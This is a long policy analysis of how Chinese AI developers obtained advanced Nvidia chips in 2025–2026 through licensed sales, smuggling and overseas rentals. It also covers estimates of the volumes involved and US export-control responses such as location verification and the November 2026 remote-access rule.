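A stockpile of 600,000 chips is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. The company reported $2.4 billion in sales of licensed Hopper products, the family that includes the H200, to China for the quarter ending 25 October. That would be only $4,000 per chip for 600,000 chips. An eight-chip H200 server cost about $900,000 on the mainland's unofficial market in late October, three times its price a year earlier. Even the earlier price was about $37,500 per chip, though that includes the rest of the server and the middlemen's profit. At $20,000 to $37,500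 per chip, $2.4 billion would buy only 64,000 to 120,000 H200s. Sales in the previous quarter don't explain the difference, because China accounted for less than 1% of Nvidia's data center revenue in that quarter, according to *U.S. Approves 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026). Either the sources overestimated the stockpile or it includes chips that Nvidia has not yet counted as sold to China.

On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper products to China and had left them out of its sales forecast. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI* reports that Jensen Huang, the previous chief executive and the most prominent advocate of selling to China, has since returned to Nvidia. The halt may therefore not last.

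### A forecast that depended on Beijing

The legal channel looked much more important earlier in the year. In one forecast from the first half of 2026, China would acquire compute equal to about 320,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips that year, with a 90% interval of 150,000 to 600,000. Legally imported H200s would supply about 60% of the total and Huawei's chips about 25%. Smuggled chips and those that Huawei had illegally obtained from foreign factories would make up the rest. The forecast did not count rented chips.

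A B300 performs roughly 2.3 to 2.5 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H200, so 60% of the total would be about 450,000 H200s. Known deliveries are much smaller. Even if ten companies had each received 10,000 chips, they would have less than a quarter of that number. However, if the Hong Kong stockpile is as large as reported, the forecast was close on how many chips would be shipped but wrong about whether Beijing would let them in.

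Suppose the chips China was expected to acquire in 2026 would have doubled its compute. Without the legal 60% of those chips, its compute would grow only 1.4-fold. If effective compute otherwise grows sixfold a year, the lead-time formula implies that the shortfall adds about 2.4 months to the leader's lead, provided Chinese developers don't replace the missing chips from other sources. That extra time is useful, but would not by itself cover a six-month approval process.

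The gain is also insecure. H200 deliveries need both a US license and China's permission to import the chips, so either government can block them. In 2026 Beijing limited deliveries more than Washington did, to reduce its dependence on American technology, and it could reverse that policy at any time. If the 600,000 chips exist, their release would give Chinese developers enough compute for six 100,000-H100e runs, perhaps within months. An approval-bound developer that had planned a long review around the current shortage would have little time to adjust.

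The small number of deliveries is therefore weak evidence that export controls work. High prices on the unofficial market show that chips are scarce in China, but Beijing's import limits also contribute to that scarcity. Because both governments restrict the same chip, the evidence does not show what would happen if only the United States did.

### The argument for managed sales

Supporters of the H200 policy argue that a complete ban helps China's chipmakers. If Chinese developers can't buy from Nvidia, they have to buy from Huawei, which then gains revenue, experience and programmers who write software for its chips. Limited sales of an older product, they say, would keep developers dependent on American hardware, which the United States could cut off later. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* reports that Huang argued that excluding American companies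 from China could benefit their competitors there, and that Kessler said controlled H200 sales "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

Opponents reply that the sales strengthen China's AI developers immediately. According to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026), Mast told a hearing in January 2026 that China would probably overtake the United States in AI if it could buy Nvidia's chips freely. Witnesses doubted that China was about to take the lead, but they also warned that access to better chips could greatly advance its AI and military ambitions.

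Supporters and opponents of H200 sales to China disagree mainly about whether an imported chip replaces a Chinese one. If Chinese factories make fewer chips because customers prefer Nvidia's, the sales could weaken China's chip industry without giving the country more compute. But if Chinese factories already sell everything they can make, each imported H200 adds to China's total. The second case looks more likely in 2026, because a shortage of high-bandwidth memory probably limited Chinese output more than a lack of customers did, and buyers were paying three times the previous year's price for H200 servers.

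Managed sales could still slow Chinese chipmakers in the long run by reducing their revenue and keeping programmers on Nvidia's software. But the imported chips work for years, so the sales would lengthen the lead only if they reduced the compute from future Chinese production by more than the compute sold. There is no good estimate of that reduction. If an approval-bound developer needs its lead in the next year or two, the sales would add to China's compute before any benefit arrived.

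Beijing's policy further weakens the argument. It admits some H200s for training and reserves inference for Chinese processors, so China gets American chips where its own are weakest, and Huawei keeps customers in what is probably the larger market. If the policy works, China will gain compute without becoming very dependent on American chips. However, Beijing's caution suggests that it takes the risk of dependence seriously, and the small quantities it has admitted limit the damage to an American lead.

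Critics also question how carefully officials reviewed the licenses. Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD together received approval for 272,000 chips, or 31% of the total, and all four are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military-backed companies. Outlook India reports that Chris McGuire, a former US official, called this share "astonishing" and doubted that the Commerce Department had conducted a serious national security review. The department replied that the January rule had added significant security requirements. The Pentagon's list does not by itself prohibit exports, so the approvals did not necessarily break the rules. But they show that a rule written for national security can still permit large sales to companies that the US government links to China's military.

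Congress has sought more control over such sales. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a bill that would give Congress oversight of advanced AI chip exports similar to its oversight of arms sales, according to The Star's *US lawmakers seek oversight of AI chip sales after Nvidia's China win* (2026). Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reports that the vote was 42 to 2, despite White House opposition. In late November, several export control bills, including one that would require chips to verify their location, were under consideration for the annual defense bill, which Congress expected to pass in December. A law of this kind would make it harder for a president acting alone to reopen the legal channel, but it would not affect chips already waiting in Hong Kong.

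## Chip smuggling

Chinese developers also obtain unlicensed chips through smuggling. These chips may have brought roughly as much computing power into China in 2025 as Huawei produced that year, but nobody has counted them and estimates vary widely.

Most smuggling begins with a legal sale. Prosecutors and reporters describe an approved buyer in a third country, an intermediary that sends the chips on, and a reseller in China. Diversion occurs when a chip goes somewhere other than its authorized destination. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, says in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* that a shipment can be a handful of chips or 10,000 that go straight into a data center. Reselling restricted chips is legal inside China, so resellers there operate fairly openly. In August 2024 the New York Times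 found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell them, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026).

A server rack with 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips turned up in a Shanghai data center. Gigabyte, the Taiwanese company that built it, traced the serial numbers to a Malaysian customer that had legally received the rack as a sample in late 2025, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026). Gigabyte said it had obtained every export permit and had signed agreements that barred resale to restricted destinations.

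### Estimating from known cases

Epoch AI estimates total smuggling in two ways, one based on chips leaving the legal supply chain and the other on chips for sale in China. For the first, it compiled a database of twelve alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, drawn from indictments and investigative reporting. The cases involve about 157,000 chips, or about 282,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). Two cases make up almost 90% of that: servers from the American manufacturer Supermicro (141,000 H100e) and chips missing from the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed (111,000 H100e).

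Some of the allegations may be false, and some diverted chips may never have reached China. Epoch AI therefore counts between half and all of the Supermicro servers, and between none and all of the missing Megaspeed chips. It also reduces the total by about a fifth to allow for inaccurate reporting.

A larger correction raises the estimate to account for cases that journalists and investigators haven't found. Epoch AI assumes they have detected about 25% of the diverted compute, with a 90% range of 10% to 80%. It bases this partly on detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). Chip smuggling is probably easier to detect than some other illegal trades, because catching a repeat smuggler often exposes earlier shipments.

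A simplified calculation shows how much depends on the detection rate. With the middle value for each of the other adjustments, the known cases come to about 153,000 H100e:

(0.75 × 141,000 + 0.5 × 111,000 + 30,000) × 0.8 ≈ 153,000

If that is 25% of the total, smugglers diverted about 610,000 H100e. The total is 190,000 if it is 80%, and 1.5 million if it is 10%. Epoch AI's full simulation, which repeatedly draws random values for all the uncertain inputs, gives a median of 530,000 and a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Varying the detection rate alone from 10% to 80% therefore produces nearly the whole interval. The Megaspeed allegations affect the estimate less. At a 25% detection rate, the simplified total is about 430,000 if none of the missing chips went to China and 790,000 if all did.

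### Estimating from the Chinese market

The second method multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 sellers, each selling roughly 200 to 12,000 chips a year. For example, 75 sellers with 1,600 chips each would sell 120,000 chips a year, and a few very large sellers could raise that considerably. For 2025, Epoch AI widens the range to 20 to 200 sellers because fewer reporters counted them that year.

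Epoch AI also allows for larger sales between April and July 2025, when the United States had stopped sales of the H20. Chinese distributors sold more than $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips in those three months, according to Financial Times reporting in *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*. Epoch AI then assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such sellers and scales up its estimate to include the rest. This method gives a median of 700,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

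Epoch AI combines the two methods by taking weighted averages of their simulated results, giving more weight to the known cases. The combined median is 660,000 H100e through the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That median is closer to the market estimate, despite its lower weight, because both sets of results include a few very high values, and averaging them raises the median. Averaging also narrows the interval, which is justified only if the two methods make independent errors. Both rely on some of the same journalism, so the true uncertainty may be larger.

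Smuggled chips would then make up about a third of China's computing power and 3% of the world's. At the top of the interval, they would make up most of China's computing power.

### Other estimates and a check against trade data

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated smuggling in 2024, and an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk extended its figures to 2025. Epoch AI compares the results with its own:

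| | CNAS for 2024, ChinaTalk for 2025 | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in 2024 | 136,000 | 169,000 |
| Chips in 2025 | 216,000 | 280,000 |
| H100e in 2024 | 103,000 | 159,000 |
| H100e in 2025 | 312,000 | 480,000 |
| Total H100e through 2025 | 452,000 | 663,000 |
| 90% interval for the total | 194,000 to 1.3 million | 294,000 to 1.6 million |

Epoch AI's median for the total number of chips is about 23% higher than ChinaTalk's, but its median for total compute is 47% higher. The difference comes mainly from which chips each assumes were smuggled. For 2025, Epoch AI assumes about half were Blackwells, which are more than twice as fast as an H100, while ChinaTalk assumed more H100s. The Supermicro indictment and the Financial Times' reporting both support a large share of Blackwells.

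ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI modeled its market estimate on the CNAS method. The rough agreement among these three estimates is weaker evidence than agreement among independent studies would be.

Customs records offer a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. If the $3.2 billion gap consisted entirely of AI servers at the average price in the Supermicro case, it would equal about 180,000 H100e, or a little over a quarter of Epoch AI's median. Customs agencies sometimes value the same goods differently or attribute them to different countries, so the gap doesn't prove smuggling. But it makes the lowest estimates harder to believe, since it covers only one route.

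Procurement and shipping documents reveal much less. C4ADS, an American nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, traced only 56 chips, worth $1.7 million, to purchases through Chinese research institutions between July 2025 and January 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. C4ADS (2026) says its findings almost certainly understate the volume.

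### Supermicro

In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people associated with Supermicro, including co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, with conspiring to divert servers to China. The company is not a defendant. According to Converge Digest, the indictment describes about $2.5 billion of server purchases in 2024 and 2025, and specifically alleges that about $510 million of those servers reached China between late April and mid-May 2025. At the average price implied by Epoch AI's figures, $510 million corresponds to about 29,000 H100e.

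The alleged scheme began around October 2023, almost two and a half years before the charges. According to the indictment, a Commerce Department officer who went to inspect stored servers in December 2025 was shown dummies, because the real servers had already gone to China. Fortune (2026) reports that Liaw received news of other smuggling arrests in August 2025 and, prosecutors say, kept working with the other two defendants.

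One of them, the contractor Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls (The Indian Express, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). The plea is strong evidence that diversion took place, but it doesn't show how much of the $2.5 billion of hardware reached China.

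The authorities also acted sooner than the gap between the first shipments and the indictment suggests. BIS had put a hold on Supermicro's shipments to the buyer well before prosecutors made the case public.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, containing at least 136,000 chips, according to Bloomberg reporting that Epoch AI quotes. Nvidia's survey of Megaspeed's sites found the equivalent of about 86,000, so Epoch AI counts 50,000 as missing. Those chips may have been diverted to China, or they may be in storage or at sites that the survey missed.

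The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024, asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025 and inspected a site with Singaporean authorities that June. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the same month, and the Justice Department later took over the criminal investigation. MeriTalk takes this timeline from a statement the two departments issued on 17 November 2026.

On 23 November the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six related companies to the Entity List, so anyone sending them controlled US technology needs a license. The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* reports that the department will probably refuse such licenses. Megaspeed says it is a lawful business that complies with export controls. Investigators have not established that it diverted chips, and Singapore is investigating separately, according to Mint.

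Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed 17 months before the listing, so the delay may have done little to increase Megaspeed's direct supply from Nvidia. But it let other suppliers deal with the company without the listing's extra license requirement.

### Why enforcement is slow

Part of the reason is limited capacity. Transformer describes BIS's resources as extremely constrained, and BIS investigators have to follow chips through many companies and countries. But the government also chose to delay some listings. Before Megaspeed, the Commerce Department had added no company to the Entity List since October 2025. The Korea Times, citing Reuters, reports that the department held off on listing more than 100 companies that officials had flagged as security risks while the Trump administration tried to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing.

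The United States also depends on the countries that chips pass through. Malaysia has required permits for exporting and transshipping American AI chips since 2025. In October 2026 its customs officers intercepted 30 servers worth $12.2 million, according to the Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026). But the Malaysian government admits that it lacks specific laws to stop the physical re-export of chips, according to The Rakyat Post. Since 19 November the United States has required licenses for shipments to Malaysia and four other countries. Nvidia has reportedly told its manufacturing partners to pause AI server shipments to Malaysia and three of its neighbors.

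Slow enforcement is especially damaging to export controls because a smuggled chip keeps working for years. A conviction may deter other smugglers, but it doesn't recover the computing power.

### How location verification works

Location verification would let regulators check where a chip is without visiting it. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains that satellite positioning is a poor fit because its signals often can't penetrate data center walls and are easy to fake. Most proposals rely on measuring the delay of a network signal instead.

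A "landmark" server at a known location sends a message to the chip, which replies with a cryptographic proof of its identity. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers per millisecond. If the reply arrives after t milliseconds, the chip's distance d from the landmark, in kilometers, is therefore at most

d = 300 × t / 2

The division by two accounts for the round trip. If a chip replies to a server in Kuala Lumpur within 10 milliseconds, it must be within 1,500 kilometers of that server. Shenzhen is about 2,500 kilometers away, so a reply from there would take at least about 17 milliseconds.

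A fast reply can show that a chip is not in China, but a slow reply is inconclusive. Signals in optical fiber travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, and a busy or indirect connection adds further delay. Near a border, landmarks also have to be close to the chips. Hanoi is less than 200 kilometers from China, so a reply from a chip there would have to arrive in about a millisecond to rule China out.

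A chip that is switched off or disconnected sends no reply, which may justify an inspection but doesn't reveal where the chip is. The method also fails if someone can copy the secret key that identifies the chip. It cannot show who is using the chip, so it would not detect a Chinese developer renting it remotely.

*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 paper from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, concludes that signal-based checks would help produce leads and raise smugglers' costs. It recommends physical inspections to follow up the leads and a central body to track where each chip should be. It also warns that the method has significant shortcomings that have received too little attention.

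Location verification would be cheap compared with the sums smugglers handle. IAPS estimates that it would need 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, according to Transformer. The software update for the chips might cost less than $1 million. CSET describes the cost as feasible but "non-trivial".

### Nvidia's objections and the Chip Security Act

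In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across data centers and could show which country a chip is in. A customer involved in smuggling would have little reason to use it voluntarily. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025, would require some form of verification for exported AI chips and oblige companies to report credible information about diversion.

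Nvidia has resisted endorsing the bill and says its chips should contain no backdoors or kill switches. However, *The Chip Security Act*, a CAIS Action Fund campaign page in favor of the bill, points out that the bill states that it does not require a kill switch or any other mechanism that hinders a chip's functions. It is harder to dismiss Nvidia's commercial concern that foreign customers who distrust chips that report their location may buy from a competitor, although Huawei's chips remain far behind in quality and quantity.

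The Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could implement them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the representatives never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

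The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in March 2026. That version lets the Commerce Department choose among several mechanisms, including signal-based checks and periodic on-site audits. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that inspections need to be random or at very short notice, since a company could otherwise move incriminating equipment before inspectors arrive. The alleged use of dummy servers in the Supermicro case supports this objection.

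In July lawmakers moved to add the bill and two other export control measures to the annual defense bill. Beijing called such restrictions a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The defense bill was still pending in late November. Even if Congress passes the committee's version in December 2026, the Commerce Department could take until December 2027 to impose the requirement, which would not affect chips already in China.

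### Can smuggled chips support a frontier run?

Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 H100e would be enough for six frontier runs of 100,000 H100e each, but only if a few developers controlled all the chips. Many sellers deal in small quantities. One told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. Nvidia has called building data centers from smuggled products "a losing proposition", though it has an interest in discouraging such purchases.

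The largest alleged cases involve enough chips for a serious training cluster. A training run that takes 100 days on 100,000 H100e could be done in nine months on about 37,000 H100e, or roughly 16,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips. The servers that prosecutors say reached China in a few weeks of 2025 amount to almost 80% of that. But they may have gone to several buyers, since the indictment describes a network of brokers. A House committee has concluded that DeepSeek developed a model with restricted Nvidia chips, a claim discussed in a later section.

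Smuggled chips also cost more, perhaps 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. If a third of a developer's chips carried that premium, the average price it paid per chip would rise by 17% to 33%. That is a real handicap, but it probably wouldn't stop a company that could otherwise afford a frontier training run.

Scattered chips can help with a frontier run even if they never join the training cluster. A developer can use them for experiments or to serve customers, which frees its legally acquired chips for training, so it makes sense to count all smuggled compute when estimating a lead.

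Epoch AI's figures imply that China had about 1.2 million H100e from legal and domestic sources at the end of 2025. If effective compute grows sixfold a year, the lead-time formula suggests that smuggling at the median estimate shortened the American lead by about three months. The 90% interval corresponds to about one and a half to six months. This estimate compares countries rather than individual developers, and it is of little use for assessing unconstrained competitors elsewhere, most of whom can buy the same chips legally.

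Complete success against smuggling would therefore probably not cover a six-month approval process by itself, especially if Chinese developers rented computing power abroad instead.

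## Renting restricted chips in data centers abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese developer could rent Nvidia's newest chips in a Malaysian or Japanese data center and train a model on them over the internet, even though shipping the same chips to China was illegal. Estimates from 2026 suggest that rented chips supply between about a fifth and just over a third of the compute available to Chinese developers.

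### Why renting was mostly legal

Export controls apply to goods, software and technical information sent to a foreign recipient. When an engineer in Hangzhou trains a model on a server in Malaysia, the chips stay in Malaysia. BIS had advised that selling computing capacity fell outside its rules because the provider was "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user" (quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026).

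The rules did limit who could own the chips. Since October 2023 they had covered the overseas operations of companies headquartered in China, so ByteDance needed a license to put its own restricted chips in Malaysia. Sellers also needed a license to export chips on a Chinese company's behalf. According to WilmerHale, BIS now says this requirement covers chips for a data center where one Chinese company remotely uses more than half of the compute, and it wants firms that violated the requirement to come forward. Some of the largest deals, in which an operator built a site mainly for one Chinese tenant, may therefore have needed a license all along.

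BIS could have gone further by banning rentals to Chinese companies as a condition of its chip export licenses. In *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, Tan (2026) suggests that officials held back because they did not yet see remote access as an imminent threat.

### Who rented, and where

Companies began renting restricted chips soon after the controls took effect. According to Slashdot's *Chinese AI Groups Use Cloud Services To Evade US Chip Export Controls*, the Financial Times reported in March 2023 that iFlytek, a voice recognition company that the US government blacklisted in 2019, was renting Nvidia's A100 chips.

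Renting grew after April 2025, when the United States restricted Nvidia's H20 chip. Alibaba and ByteDance moved parts of their large training runs to data centers in Singapore and Malaysia, according to Financial Times sources cited by Jacobs in *Alibaba and ByteDance are moving AI training offshore*. DeepSeek kept training inside China because it had accumulated enough Nvidia chips before the latest bans.

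Tan also cites INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center, and Tencent, which agreed in December 2025 to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s. Many Chinese customers in Southeast Asia have reserved capacity for five to seven years, so deals from 2025 could supply them until 2030 or later.

Three data centers in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, hold about 94% of the overseas compute that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. Most of the rest is at a site that the American company Oracle uses on the Indonesian island of Batam. Tracked capacity in Johor and Batam grew by about 700,000 H100e between January and October 2026. Smaller sites are easier to miss, so the true concentration is probably lower. But if most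 rented chips are in a few large buildings, they should be much easier to police than smuggled ones.

Chinese companies have also tried to own chips in the region. Caixin's *China Tech Firms Drive AI Data Center Boom in Southeast Asia* (2026) describes Chinese cloud companies expanding in Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. Licensing records that Congress published in November 2026 show that ByteDance and Alibaba applied for 1.12 million H200s for their own data centers in those three countries. BIS returned the applications without a decision. Approval would have added about as much compute as all the chips Chinese companies were renting.

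### How much compute Chinese developers rent

Cloud providers don't publish how much compute they rent to Chinese customers. A ChinaTalk analyst asked the four largest American providers, and none would say.

*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) estimates an upper and a lower bound. The upper bound starts with the roughly 20 million H100e sold worldwide from 2022 through 2025. Subtracting sales to China and to companies that don't offer cloud services leaves about 16 million, and subtracting what American frontier developers use leaves 11 million. After sorting through Nvidia's smaller customers, King estimated that about 9 million H100e were available for anyone to rent. Chinese companies share that market with other customers, so they surely rent far less. The lower bound of 670,000 H100e counts the rentals that journalists and researchers have reported, and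 King thinks the true figure is probably close to it.

In April 2026, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* used a simulation to estimate how much compute Chinese companies rent abroad. It assigned a range of possible sizes to each known project in Southeast Asia and to groups of data centers elsewhere, then applied a multiplier to account for undiscovered rentals. The largest uncertainty was the size of ByteDance's cluster with Oracle in Johor.

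In October, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, published an estimate that counts rented capacity along with Chinese-made, legally imported and smuggled chips. The figures below come from ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian-language news report.

| Estimate | Rented compute in H100e | Share of China's total |
|---|---|---|
| King, May 2026 | 670,000 to 9 million | not given |
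| ChinaTalk, April 2026 | 1.03 million (range 600,000 to 1.8 million) | 37% |
| Institute for Progress, 2026 | 1 million | 22% |
| ChinaTalk, November 2026 | about 1.2 million | about 20% |
| Institute for Progress, forecast for end of 2027 | 2.8 million | 32% |

Most estimates for 2026 are close to a million H100e, but they rely on many of the same news reports, so they could have the same errors. Estimates of rented compute as a share of China's total vary more because analysts disagree about the rest of China's compute. ChinaTalk's April total was 2.8 million H100e, while its November figures imply about 6 million. New chips explain some of that increase, but ChinaTalk also changed its model.

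Network delay between China and the data centers seems unlikely to stop Chinese developers from using rented chips for large training runs, though the April article suggested it might. The chips need fast links to each other but not to the engineers, so a developer can run the whole job in Johor and download the finished model. By November, ChinaTalk estimated that rented clusters made up a third of the compute China could use for its most advanced models. This was larger than their share of all the compute China could use, because rented clusters are bigger than most clusters of Chinese-made chips.

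Renting would be even more important under the Institute for Progress forecast. The institute expects Chinese developers to gain 4.2 million H100e by the end of 2027, including 1.8 million through rentals. It published the forecast before the United States restricted such rentals.

### The November 2026 rule

BIS released its remote access rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. The announcement describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, wording that reflects a dispute within the government over whether to issue it.

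The central provision, section 744.24 of the export regulations, requires a license to supply advanced chips to a foreign data center if the supplier knows that the data center gives, or will give, certain companies access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP". Aggregate TPP is the sum of the chips' total processing performance. The rule covers access by companies headquartered in Macau or in one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. It also covers companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places, such as a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba.

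The rule covers chips that are already installed because it treats a change of use as a "transfer". If a Malaysian operator lawfully imported chips for local customers and later rents them to ByteDance, it needs a license even though no chip has moved. The same requirement applies to American companies' data centers abroad.

Operators cannot avoid the threshold by splitting a cluster between buildings, because the rule adds up the compute in "linked data centers", meaning sites whose networks let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data. The rule also covers intermediaries. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) explains that a license is required if the supplier knows the data center's customer is training a model for a Chinese company, or just providing a model to one.

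Data centers that already provide a "significant volume" of compute to companies from the listed countries must obtain a license, not just apply for one, by 17 February 2027 to continue. The rule does not define "significant volume", though A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) suggests that it probably includes anything above 12 million TPP.

BIS will consider license applications case by case, so the rule's effect will depend on how many it approves. Under case-by-case review earlier in 2026, BIS approved the sale of more than 879,000 chips to China.

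Commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products and content, are exempt if the supplier files information with BIS. The exemption excludes systems that generate content, but the same chips can usually do both. The exemption could matter a great deal in Johor, where the operator DayOne runs the two largest sites. DayOne gets 69% of its revenue from a customer that ChinaTalk believes is ByteDance, which needs enormous amounts of compute to recommend videos on TikTok. Chris McGuire, the former US official, told ChinaTalk that a broad interpretation of the exemption could create "a loophole you can drive a Mack truck through".

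A separate provision requires licenses for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of diversion unusually high, regardless of who will use them. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the supplier reports each month what it shipped and to whom. That exemption does not let them rent to Chinese customers above the threshold. Commerce may add more countries and could also use import restrictions against governments that tolerate evasion, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

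The rule also affects companies that design chips in China and have them made abroad. BIS presumes that certain chips from advanced factories are restricted data center chips unless someone shows otherwise. According to National Law Review, the rule removes two ways for foundries and packaging companies to overcome that presumption for designers from China and some other countries. The Financial Times reports that TSMC and Samsung have begun to pause shipments to ByteDance, Baidu and phone makers such as Xiaomi. The rule also repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, and with it a control on exporting the parameters of trained models.

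### What a developer can train below the threshold

An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so 12 million TPP equals about 758 H100s:

12,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 758

The threshold also equals about 333 of Nvidia's faster B200s. That is less than half of what the AI Diffusion Rule would have let companies export as a small order without a license.

A cluster of 758 H100s is still enough to train a substantial model. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model took 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800 chips. The H800 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100, so the run would take this cluster 2,788,000 / 758 ≈ 3,680 hours, or about five months. This excludes the compute DeepSeek used for earlier experiments.

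A frontier run is far out of reach. Suppose a run takes 5 × 10^26 FLOP and the chips sustain 40% of their peak speed. With 16-bit arithmetic, an H100 performs at most 989 trillion operations per second, so the run would take

5 × 10^26 / (758 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4) ≈ 1.7 × 10^9 seconds

or about 53 years. Using 8-bit arithmetic throughout would halve that to about 26 years. To finish in 100 days with 16-bit arithmetic, a developer would need about 146,000 H100s, more than 190 times the threshold.

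The known deals are well above the limit too:

| Rental | Chips | Approximate H100e | Multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech in Indonesia | 2,300 Blackwells | 5,200 | 7 |
| Tencent in Japan | 15,000 B200s | 34,000 | 45 |
| Tencent from Oracle, canceled in November 2026 | 100,000, type not reported | at least 100,000 | at least 130 |

The first row assumes B200s, and the last assumes chips at least as fast as an H100. Tan points out that INF Tech's chips were enough to adapt an existing frontier model, but far too few to train a new one. The rule would still require a license for them.

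The threshold is therefore low enough to catch any foreign rental that could support a frontier training run, along with many that couldn't. Universities, start-ups and companies that adapt someone else's model can still rent chips below it. If running one copy of a model takes a few dozen chips, 758 H100s could run about twenty or thirty copies, enough for a small business but not for a service with millions of users. The rule therefore limits the number of Chinese frontier developers more than it limits everyone else's access to existing capabilities.

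A company might try to rent just under the limit at many unrelated sites. It would need about 132 sites to collect 100,000 H100e, and connecting them for a single training run would probably make them "linked". But it could still use them for separate experiments or to serve customers, which would free its chips in China for training. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer adds that the rule is unclear about whether an operator must add up the compute it provides to different restricted customers. If not, one data center could serve many Chinese companies that each stay below the threshold.

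### Checking who the customer is

A cloud provider can't refuse a restricted customer without knowing who the customer is. *Governing Through the Cloud*, a 2024 paper by Lennart Heim and colleagues, proposed using cloud providers as intermediaries between governments and AI developers. Providers would keep records on their customers, verify what they do and cut off any that break the rules. The paper argued that providers could often tell how much compute a customer had used, and whether it was for training or inference, without reading confidential data.

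The Biden administration proposed a customer identification rule for cloud providers in January 2024. Commerce had still not implemented the rule in April 2026, when ChinaTalk called for it to do so. The November rule is less direct because it makes chip suppliers responsible for asking foreign data centers about their customers.

A supplier must ask how the data center screens its customers and whether companies from the listed countries own or control them. If the data center can't or won't answer, the supplier must resolve the problem before shipping. Otherwise the rule presumes that the supplier knew about a prohibited use, so not asking doesn't protect it. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that "knowledge" already includes awareness of a high probability of such use.

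Finding the real customer will be harder. Tan warns that shell companies can hide who owns a renter, private networks can disguise its location, and developers can split work across several clusters. Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company under investigation for diversion, was at one point due to rent 68.4 megawatts of capacity from a Johor operator. An operator that checked only its direct customer would have seen a company from Singapore. If operators have no contractual right to ask about their customers' customers, they will have to renegotiate existing agreements.

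Controls are also harder to enforce on chips already in place. BIS's main threat against operators that continue without a license is to restrict their future imports. That threat is serious for a company that expects to buy new Nvidia chips every year, but less so for one that already has all the chips it needs. Legal penalties may also be hard to impose on a foreign operator with no business in the United States.

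Because BIS has so little capacity, most of the checking will fall to companies that lose revenue when they turn customers away. Some independent information may soon come from Malaysia, where the trade minister has said data centers will have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

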